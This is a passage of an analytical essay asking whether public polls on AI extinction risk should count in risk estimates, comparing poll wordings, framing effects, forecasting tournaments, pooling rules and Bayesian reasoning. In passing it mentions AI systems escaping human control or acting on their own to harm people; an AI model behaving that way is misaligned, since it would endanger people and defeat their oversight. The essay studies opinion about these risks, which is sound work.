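# Should public opinion count in estimates of AI extinction risk? Evidence, democratic legitimacy and what polls measure

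## What the polls ask and how their figures meet expert estimates

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and some who study it, believe that a sufficiently advanced system could cause human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad routes, in which people either turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Nobody can calculate the chance of either from past cases, because there are none, so every published figure is somebody's judgement. Researchers and forecasters usually state theirs as a probability. Polling firms usually ask members of the public to choose from a set of phrases, then publish the percentage who picked each one. Both kinds of figure are written as percentages, and journalists and compilers of risk estimates present them side by side. Whether the public's figures should count in an estimate of the risk depends first on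 what they measure.

Three American polls taken within a year gave very different figures for public concern that AI will destroy humanity. In October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% of adults thought this likely. In June 2026 the figure in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) was 27%. In September 2026 a poll by the London firm Public First for Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The polls probably measured different things, since otherwise concern would have halved in about seven months and then more than doubled in a little over three.

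The pollsters asked different questions. Opinion may well also have moved between the polls, and the September poll came just after a burst of warnings from people inside the AI companies.

| | Yahoo/YouGov | The Argument | Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 23–27 October 2025 | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 13–15 September 2026 |
| Respondents | 1,770 adults | 3,008 registered voters | 2,064 adults |
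| Outcome | AI "will destroy humanity" | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| Answers behind the headline | Very likely (20%), somewhat likely (34%) | Likely | Almost certain (17%), significant risk (20%), moderate risk (26%) |
| Headline figure | 53% (after rounding) | 27% | 63% |

The polls' headline figures differ mostly because of which answers are added up. Public First offered a scale of risk, and its 63% includes everyone who chose "moderate" or higher. Excluding "moderate" lowers the figure to 37%, and counting only "almost certain" lowers it to 17%. Yahoo/YouGov's 53% falls to 20% if only "very likely" counts. With these stricter cutoffs, the three polls are within ten points of each other, though that doesn't prove they agree, since "very likely" and "almost certain" are different phrases.

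The outcomes also differ, because a respondent could consider humanity "destroyed" if civilisation collapsed but some people survived, whereas extinction leaves no survivors. YouGov asked about "some point in the future" without setting a deadline, and offered no "not sure" option on this item, so undecided people had to choose a side. At the low end of Public First's scale, Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

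### Four kinds of question

The Yahoo/YouGov item is a question of *verbal likelihood*, in which respondents read a prediction and pick a phrase for how likely it is. The Argument and Public First asked the same kind of question, though Public First's phrases described the size of a risk. Such phrases have no fixed meaning. YouGov listed four other predictions about AI alongside this one, and majorities called each of them likely. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it. Respondents had no "not sure" option, and at least 24% must have called both predictions likely (61 + 63 − 100). The two are very nearly incompatible, and incompatible predictions can't both be more likely than not. So many respondents either used "somewhat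 likely" to mean something like "I could see that happening", or judged each prediction without comparing it with the others.

Other pollsters ask about *concern*. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In an early wave of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September 2026, reports that 73% were concerned, 38% of them "very". Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to be concerned about than a claim that AI *will* end the human race. The two figures alone don't show how much of the thirty-point gap comes from that wording and how much from fifteen months of news.

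Concern also differs from belief, because it depends on how bad an event would be and on a person's temperament, as well as on how probable the event seems. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred may reasonably be very concerned, while a fatalist who puts it at one in two may have stopped worrying. The concern may not be about AI in particular, either. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41% were concerned, close to the 43% when it named AI. Some of that 41% may have had AI in mind, and others nuclear weapons.

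Pollsters less often ask the public for a *numerical probability*, the only one of the four kinds that yields an answer in the same unit as an expert's. Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone may register and post forecasts, estimated the probability that no living humans would remain on 1 January 2100, from any cause. Their median estimate as of July 2019 was 1% and their mean was 8%, according to a database of risk estimates compiled by Aird (2020). These users are volunteers who like forecasting, so they are a poor stand-in for the lay respondents of an opinion poll, who are questioned regardless of their knowledge of AI or skill at prediction. Some polls do put numerical questions to the general public, but the answers can vary widely with the format in which people must write the number.

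Finally, a pollster can ask people to name the threats that might cause extinction, without asking about AI specifically. If the question is open-ended, the answer depends heavily on how readily a subject comes to mind. More often the pollster supplies a list. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey from August of that year, 1,128 adult citizens could pick up to three of eleven listed causes as the most likely to lead to human extinction, or answer "other" or "don't know". Nuclear war came first with 55%, then climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" got 16%, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. An open-ended question would probably have produced even fewer mentions of AI, because a list reminds people of things they would not have thought of.

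The same firm did the fieldwork for the poll that produced that 16% and, ten weeks later, for the Yahoo/YouGov poll that produced the 53%. Humanity can go extinct only once, so anyone who gives AI a better than even chance of causing its extinction must rank AI above every other cause. If a majority of Americans had held that view in October, far more than 16% should have put AI among their top three causes in August. The two polls sampled different people, and "destroy" may mean less than extinction. Even so, few of those who answered "somewhat likely" can have held a settled belief that AI will probably wipe everyone out.

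Some polls cited in the same news coverage are not about extinction. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that half of Americans rate "significant harm to humanity" as very likely if companies build advanced AI without adequate protections. Significant harm is a lesser outcome than extinction, and because the question is conditional, a person who expects adequate protections can agree and still expect no harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that could include an AI agent draining bank accounts.

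### A share of people is not a probability

The most common misreading of these polls is to take "53% think it likely" to mean "there is a 53% chance". Few people would write the second statement, but it is easy to come close to it. According to the headline of Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), a column about the Yahoo/YouGov poll, most Americans think that AI "will destroy humanity one day", though only 20% of respondents called this even "very likely". Landymore's headline describes a majority as "terrified", but Public First asked about the size of a risk, not about fear.

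A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A poll respondent who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will cause human extinction has a credence of 0.1 in that claim.

Suppose ten people have these credences:

0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80

Suppose also that each of them calls an event this serious "likely" if its probability is at least 0.10. A pollster will then report that 50% of the group think extinction likely. If they instead reserve the word for probabilities above 0.50, the pollster will report 10%. The group's credences are the same in both cases, with a mean of 0.15 and a median of 0.07 (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers), so the difference comes entirely from what respondents mean by "likely".

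A group can also become far more pessimistic without any change in the share who say "likely". If the cut-off stays at 0.10 and each of the top five credences rises to 0.90, the mean rises to 0.46 but the share is still 50%.

A poll share only loosely constrains the average credence. If a share *s* of people have credences at or above a cut-off *c*, the mean can be as low as *s* × *c*, when those people are exactly at the cut-off and everybody else is at zero. It can approach *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*, when those people are certain and everybody else is just below the cut-off. For the 53% from Yahoo/YouGov, a cut-off of 0.10 puts the mean between about 5% and 58%, and a cut-off of 0.50 puts it between about 27% and 77%. Each respondent has a private cut-off that the pollster doesn't know, so the true range is wider than either. The median is slightly easier to bound, because it is at or above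 the cut-off whenever more than half of the group are, but the cut-off is still unknown.

An *aggregate* is a single figure that combines several people's credences, most familiarly their mean or median. The formula used to combine them is a *pooling rule*, and the choice of rule can change the result considerably. The ten people above have a mean of 0.15 but a median of 0.07. Metaculus's 1% and 8% differ in the same way, because a minority of high answers raises the mean but barely changes the median. The 53% is a share of respondents rather than a combination of their credences, so it is not an aggregate in this sense.

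### Where the two sorts of figure meet

The public mostly encounters expert estimates as "p(doom)", which Axios describes as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios lists several estimates, including 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who calls such numbers wild guesses. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Axios lists these figures separately, which is appropriate because some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

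Politico's 63% is consistent with most Americans agreeing with Amodei, the head of an AI company, whose estimate is 10–25%. Someone with exactly his estimate could quite naturally tick "moderate" or "significant" in the poll and so be counted in the 63%. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the public is more frightened than he is.

Two research projects avoid this by asking experts and the public for forecasts on the same questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, gathered probabilities of extinction and lesser catastrophes from specialists and from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts who need not know the subject. The organisers also surveyed members of the public. Since 2025, the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly asked experts,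 superforecasters and a public sample about the progress and effects of AI. Both projects pool answers within each group, typically as a median, and report the groups side by side without merging lay and expert figures, so readers can see that the groups disagree.

Spreadsheets that collect extinction estimates are less consistent. Aird's database, last updated in May 2020, is a good example because one sheet does both things. Under "AI", it lists estimates without a total. The philosopher Toby Ord gives about 10% for an existential catastrophe within a century, the median from a 2008 conference of risk researchers is 5% for extinction by 2100, and James Fodor, in a critique of Ord, gives 0.05%. Paul Christiano, a researcher who is also listed at about 10%, calls his figure "kind of a random number".

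The sheet does give an average for "total risk", the risk from all causes together. Because the estimates cover different periods, the sheet first converts each to a rate per century, assuming that the danger is the same every year. The philosopher John Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes 6.89% for one, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% for the years from 2003 to 2100 becomes 51.06%. The conversion leaves eight figures, of which six come from individual authors, one is the median of the 2008 conference, and one is the median of the Metaculus users. The eight figures have an unweighted mean of 18.2% a century and a median of 17.57%.

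The sheet's mean combines an open crowd with named scholars, counting all the Metaculus users together as one estimate and Rees as another. The sheet has a column of quality weights, with 10 for the conference, 3 for Metaculus and 1 for each individual, but the mean is calculated without them. Although the mean is given to two decimal places, Aird warns that the estimators had often seen one another's figures, and that most entries in a category do not estimate exactly the same thing, since some are about extinction and others about existential catastrophe more broadly.

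### Three things a lay figure might be for

Public estimates of extinction risk could be used in three ways. They could serve as *evidence*, on the epistemic ground that ordinary people's answers carry some information about how dangerous AI is, so counting them should bring the aggregate closer to the truth. They could serve as a *democratic input*, on the ground that people who stand to die in a catastrophe are owed a say in decisions about it, whether or not they are good at estimating its probability. More modestly, they could serve as a *measure of attention and wording*, which records how much the subject is on people's minds and how they respond to a particular form of question, but has no bearing on the danger and places no obligation on decision-makers.

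A figure can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans favour making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Elected officials have good reason to consider that result, but it is close to worthless as evidence about the probability of extinction, because someone who puts that probability at 0.001 and someone who puts it at 0.5 could both support the standards. The Metaculus median is more useful as an estimate, since it is a probability attached to a defined event and date and might turn out to be a good one, but it has little democratic weight because the forecasters chose themselves and represent nobody.

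The Argument's poll is most useful in the third role. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue. As a forecast, the 27% figure has all the defects of the other verbal answers, and it is a weak mandate because so few of the same people rank AI as a priority. The poll does show that people can tell a pollster AI will probably end humanity and still name other issues as the most important in politics.

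## What a respondent's answer measures

Verbal polls leave it unclear what a respondent means by "likely", and the obvious remedy is to ask for a number. The organisers of the XPT did this in a survey of 912 American college graduates from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates answered the same extinction questions as the tournament's specialists and superforecasters. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause.

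These figures look sensible. The graduates' figures fell between the specialists' medians (3% for AI and 6% for all causes) and the superforecasters' (0.38% and 1%). Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that he wondered at first whether the institute could simply have asked random people on the internet.

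The organisers then asked the same sample the question in a different form. They first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they asked the graduates to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, down from the earlier median by a factor of 600,000.

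Facts about lightning and presidents aren't evidence about AI, so the graduates can't have learned from them that the danger was smaller. The shift in their answers is a *framing effect*, a change caused by a question's wording, order or answer format when its substance stays the same. The effect is very large, but the organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell whether the format, the examples or both produced it.

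Either the change of format or the added examples could have been enough to produce the difference in answers. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and "1 in X" in lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. The examples could have helped people tell small probabilities apart, or could have led them to infer what size of number the organisers expected. The respondents were also answering the question for the second time, which may have led some to reconsider. To separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, the organisers would need four groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without them.

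In a follow-up, the institute cut the rarest events from its list of examples and asked again. Karger says that several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have chosen the lowest number to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, they had no particular number in mind, and their answers would have changed with each new list.

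The organisers also asked the graduates a third version of the question, the year in which humanity will go extinct, and the median answer was 2500. If the danger were the same every year, an even chance of extinction by 2500 would mean a chance of about 11% by 2100. That is fairly close to the 5% the graduates gave as a percentage and very far from 1 in 15 million. Few of them can have believed both 2500 and 1 in 15 million, because they would have had to think the rest of this century almost perfectly safe and the following four centuries very dangerous.

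None of this shows that 1 in 30 million is the graduates' real opinion and that 2% is an artefact. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) writes that people tend to treat very unlikely events as having no chance until they are asked about them, and then give them far too much weight. This is a reason to think 2% is too high, but it doesn't show by how much.

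Researchers can test ways of asking on events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. After a few hundred responses, some ways of asking had produced more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, though Karger warned that the result might not hold up. Even if it does, researchers will have to assume that what works for bee stings also works for extinction, where nobody can check the answers.

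Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists evidently hold firm positions, but they might still give a different probability when asked for odds instead of a percentage. When Karger was interviewed in 2024, the institute had not yet tested this on either group.

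### Numbers used as words

Karger's favourite example of a misleading number comes from Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase, a podcast host asked her for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. When the host asked whether that meant no chance at all, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." That is five times the specialists' median in the XPT, but she seems to have meant that the risk was low.

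The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who answer 50% mean that they have no idea, as in the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", rather than that an event is as likely as not. In survey data this appears as a spike, with many more people answering 50% than the numbers on either side. Such answers can distort the mean badly when the real probability is small. If 90 out of 100 people answer 1% and the other ten answer 50% because they don't know, the mean is 5.9%.

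Numbers are better than phrases for passing on a probability that somebody has already worked out. In an experiment with 1,202 people, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that people's interpretations agreed more closely with a fixed scheme of probabilities when they saw numbers, alone or beside words, than when they saw words alone. The numbers also helped them tell low probabilities from high ones. But a lay respondent who has never thought about AI extinction has no such probability to pass on.

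Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, an economics working paper, offers a more general account. It treats the number a person reports as a blend of what the person believes and a default that the question suggests:

reported probability = (1 − α) × belief + α × default

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the default. The default is an even split between the options in the question, so it is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% for each option in a four-option question.

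In one of Zihlmann's experiments, people estimated their chance of coming first in a randomly composed group of four. Those who divided the probability between "first" and "not first" gave themselves 38% on average, while those who spread it over all four places gave themselves 22%. Both groups had the same financial incentive to be accurate. The defaults were 25 points apart and the answers 16 points apart, which puts α at about 0.64. Solving the equation for the belief gives roughly 17%, so if the model is right, people who had looked overconfident in the first version were underconfident. Answers shifted in the same direction when Zihlmann varied the default for sports bettors and for participants in the German central bank's survey of inflation expectations.

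If respondents blend their own estimate with a default answer, they could report a substantial risk even when they think the risk is negligible. For example, someone who thinks the chance of AI extinction is 0.1%, but gives a default of 50% a weight of 0.3, will report about 15%.

In the best-known numerical poll on the subject, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults on 2–3 June 2023 for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It adjusted the results to match the national population. The median was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A separate model estimated that 13% would answer exactly zero.

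Zihlmann's model can't fully explain these figures. Nobody has measured α for questions about extinction, but if a respondent answers 1%, a default of 50% can have a weight of at most 0.02 in that answer. If the model applies at all, it must apply far more to some people than to others.

Each of the three summary figures would support a quite different headline. Rethink Priorities says the mean may mislead and recommends showing the whole distribution. It also cautions that people who answer in probabilities may not understand well what different probabilities imply, and expects their answers to depend heavily on the question's wording and the answer options.

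Its own earlier poll supports that caution. On 14 April, seven weeks before, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults, offering phrases instead of percentages, and estimated that 66% of the population thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". If opinion did not change between the polls, at least 16% of the public (66 + 50 − 100) would have called extinction "not at all likely" and also given it a probability of about 15% or more. Some of this large gap between the answers may reflect a real change in opinion. The polls also differed, as the April poll asked about the next 10 and 50 years, while the June poll asked about a longer period and presented an open statement in which prominent AI figures called the risk of extinction a global priority.

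### Answers composed on the spot

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse concluded that some people who give unstable answers have no opinion on the issue and answer only because an interviewer has asked. He had examined a panel of Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many of them switched sides and back without any pattern, much as if they had tossed a coin each time.

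John Zaller offered a milder version in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a mixture of often conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. One person's answer may therefore change from week to week, and will depend on what the interviewer has just mentioned. But the average of a large sample should be fairly steady as long as the mix of considerations among the public is steady.

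YouGov came close to testing this in April 2023, after critics objected to its first poll on AI and extinction. In that poll, just before the question about concern, respondents had read one question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Anyone forming an answer on the spot could draw on the alarming material they had just read.

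YouGov redesigned the poll and ran it with 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about superhuman intelligence and moved the one about "profound risks" later. It asked about human extinction in general before mentioning any cause, and then listed AI among nine possible causes. Respondents could call extinction from AI "impossible", and the 10% who did were not asked how concerned they were. In both polls, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned in the new poll, compared with 19% and 27% in the first.

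This is good evidence that concern about AI is more than noise, but it is weaker than it looks because YouGov changed many things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the alarming introduction should have lowered concern, while placing AI among nuclear weapons, world war and alien invasion might well have raised it.

The same poll also shows a clear framing effect. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nuclear weapons causing it, and 66% were concerned. Anyone concerned about the second should also be concerned about the first, so at least 23% of respondents contradicted themselves. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a specific event more probable than a general event that includes it. Zaller's account would also fit,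 since the words "nuclear weapons" bring to mind reasons for concern that "the end of the human race" may not.

A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and a quarter thought this at least somewhat likely. Some people will apparently express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes in the poll. The 25% for an alien invasion is therefore a better baseline than zero for judging the 46% for AI, which is still well above it.

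YouGov also randomly split its respondents into three groups and asked each group a different question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments on either side | 57% | 22% |
| Cites over 1,000 technology leaders who want a pause, and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| Cites the leaders and also their critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with only about 330 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of seven points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. A comparison with the first poll, which YouGov ran shortly after the leaders published their open letter, is more telling. The second wording got 69% support in that poll, eight points more than in the redesigned one. The poll's timing and the surrounding questions may therefore have mattered more than the wording.

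Some other answers have barely changed. When YouGov asked American workers whether they were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, 35% said they were in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in 2025. Rethink Priorities asked in April and June 2023 how much people worried about AI's effects on their daily lives. A random person from the June poll had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random person from the April one, where 50% would mean no change. It is more natural to suppose that the mixture of considerations behind these answers hadn't changed than that people answered at random, since random answers would need a particular bias to produce about 35% every time. But workers know something about their own jobs, and hardly anyone has comparable experience to draw on when asked about extinction.

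### Experts respond to wording too

AI researchers know far more about the subject than lay respondents do, but framing still affects their answers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would reach various milestones. Some questions fixed a probability and asked for the year by which the event would be that likely, while others fixed the number of years and asked for the probability. The two forms are logically equivalent, since both ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, but the choice of form affected the answers on every prediction in the survey. Grace and her colleagues averaged the two versions to deal with this.

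In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median date for AI matching humans at all tasks was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of human labour was 2116. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post on estimates of extinction risk, cites this gap as a sign that the experts weren't thinking carefully.

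Framing effects alone are therefore no reason to listen to researchers and ignore the public, though the size of the effects might be. Nobody has recorded an expert group changing its extinction estimate by a factor of 600,000 when a question was framed differently, but nobody seems to have tested whether experts would.

### What comes to mind

*Salience* is how readily a subject comes to mind, which is different from how probable or important a person thinks it is. An open question measures it best, because the pollster doesn't mention AI. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked roughly 300 Americans on Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. It then counts how many respondents list AI, robots or computers.

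| Survey | Listed AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, before the September warnings | 34% |

With samples this small, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't. The percentages themselves are harder to interpret. The Observatory says that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little on its own. The December 2025 figure was also higher than the 16% that YouGov got four months earlier from a more representative sample, whose respondents chose from a list that included AI. Listing AI should lead more people to mention it, so people on Prolific are probably more aware of AI than most Americans.

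Listing AI among the top three threats doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks it is to cause extinction, either. Someone who gives AI one chance in a thousand will list it if every other danger seems smaller, while someone who gives it one in ten will leave it out if war, disease and climate change seem worse. Since 2022, more people have come to think of AI when they think of extinction.

Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction appear to treat it as a political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and roughly one in fourteen of them (about 2% of all voters) also put AI among their top two issues. Among the other 73%, about one in eighteen did (about 4% of all voters). Rounding makes these ratios rough, but voters who think extinction likely seem hardly more inclined than others to rank AI that highly. Most voters who rank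 AI in their top two must have some other reason, perhaps jobs.

The 27% may not mean what they say. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks instead that the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change very fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. The two explanations are compatible. A person can sincerely hold a belief that has never affected what they do, and when a pollster asks about it, they will give an answer they have had little reason to examine.

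People who use AI more often tend to be more concerned about it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may have learned something worrying, or they may just hear more about AI. Age could also account for part of the gap, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over.

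### Liberals and conservatives

The clearest change in YouGov's series on AI ending humanity is that liberals have become more concerned. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

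AI systems improved enormously over those three years, and people of all political views could see it. If answers depended only on how capable AI seemed, both groups should have changed theirs. Something else must have made a difference, such as which news people follow or whom they believe. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found direct signs of this when it told respondents to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Zaller's theory would predict this split, since it holds that people tend to accept messages that fit their existing loyalties and resist those that don't.

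The split doesn't show which side is mistaken. Liberals may have responded correctly to evidence that conservatives dismissed, or they may have adopted a political attitude towards technology companies. Either way, a national average can rise by several points without any change among conservatives.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes AI as "not a polarized issue", while noting some partisan differences. Respondents in Engagious's first round of tests supported all six policies tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Opinions about what to do seem to depend much less on perceived risk than one might expect.

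### After the warnings of September 2026

September 2026 was a natural test of how far news can move these answers. Early in the month, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed reports of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

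Measuring what the warnings changed requires a question that the same pollster had asked before, and Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac each had one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the series began in March. Each Reuters/Ipsos poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of about four, and the rise could be chance. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac describes as "little changed" since March.

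Both questions are about what AI does to society or daily life, and a warning about extinction within a decade gives people little reason to answer them differently, so the results don't show that the public dismissed the warnings. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is more relevant, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) does report growing concern, based on a poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

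A better test would be to repeat the Existential Risk Observatory's open question, since its latest survey came before the warnings. A jump in the results would show that the news had made more people think of AI extinction. It would be much weaker evidence about the danger, because people who have all read the same story add little evidence beyond what the story contains.

Timing also matters for the Public First poll for Politico, whose fieldwork took place in the middle of the coverage. Without an earlier poll using the same question, nobody can say how much of its 63% was a settled view and how much would have faded by November.

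### Which answers survive a change of format

Comparisons between risks seem to change least when the answer format changes. When the XPT graduates answered in percentages, their median for AI was two-fifths of their median for all causes (2% against 5%). When they answered in odds, it was half (1 in 30 million against 1 in 15 million). Both medians were more than half a million times lower in odds, but the ratio between them hardly changed. This is limited evidence, since a ratio of two medians needn't match what any individual thinks, and people may just write a somewhat smaller number for the part than for the whole. Still, it is possible that the graduates had a stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers and no stable sense of how large any of them is. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel could be used to check this. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*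 explains that the panel's ninth wave asked the public, experts and superforecasters about a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity from any source, and about one on that scale directly caused by AI.

Rankings are also stable across question formats, provided that the pollster keeps asking about the same thing. Nuclear weapons or nuclear war topped YouGov's list in 2023, when people rated each cause separately, and again in August 2025, when they picked up to three. Rethink Priorities likewise concludes that AI worries the public substantially less than nuclear weapons or climate change do. AI's rank depends on whether the question is about likelihood or concern. In April 2023 it ranked fifth out of nine for concern, ahead of an asteroid impact, but seventh for likelihood, behind asteroids. It was behind them again in 2025, when YouGov asked for the most likely causes.

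Zihlmann's equation suggests why order might survive when levels don't. If two questions share the same default and people give it the same weight, the default cancels out when one subtracts one answer from the other:

difference in reported probabilities = (1 − α) × difference in beliefs

As long as α is below 1, a larger belief still produces a larger answer, although the gap between the answers is smaller than the gap between the beliefs. Likewise, when a pollster asks the same question at two dates, a rise in the answers reflects a rise in belief, provided that the question and its context haven't changed.

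Even so, a trend in answers to one question doesn't show how public opinion on AI risk in general is changing. The share of people who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity fell by nine points between April 2023 and March 2025, then partly recovered. Over roughly the same period, the share who named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction in the Observatory's surveys only went up.

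Absolute numbers change most with the response form, and a calculation of expected harm requires them. With a world population of about eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. Both estimates come from the same sample of graduates, yet a government would spend very different sums to prevent those two harms. Any average that included the graduates would depend on which of the two forms they had filled in.

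## When another person's opinion is evidence

An opinion is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to hold it when the claim is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With credences written as odds, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising them, becomes a multiplication:

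new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst's credence that AI will cause human extinction this century is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A pollster then reports that most people think this is likely. The analyst judges that this result had a probability of 0.5 if AI will cause extinction and 0.4 if it won't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.25, so the odds become 1.25 to 19 and the credence rises to about 6.2%. Anyone who would raise an estimate after this result must also be willing to lower it after the opposite one. If the pollster had found that most people think extinction is unlikely, the ratio would have been 0.5/0.6 and the credence would have fallen to about 4.2%.

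If the poll would have come out the same had the risk been low, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst should stay at 5%. A larger sample measures public opinion more precisely, but it can't connect that opinion to what AI will do.

Much of what goes into the polls seems to fail this test. The median estimate from college graduates in the XPT survey fell by a factor of 600,000 when the answer format changed, and the format doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Films about murderous robots are decades older than today's systems. But people can also see that AI has become far more capable, which is more likely if AI is going to be dangerous. The public also hears researchers' warnings, and researchers would probably give fewer of them if the danger were slight. The ratio for a typical poll is therefore probably above 1, but 1.25 is only an illustration, and 1.05 would be as easy to defend.

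### Majorities

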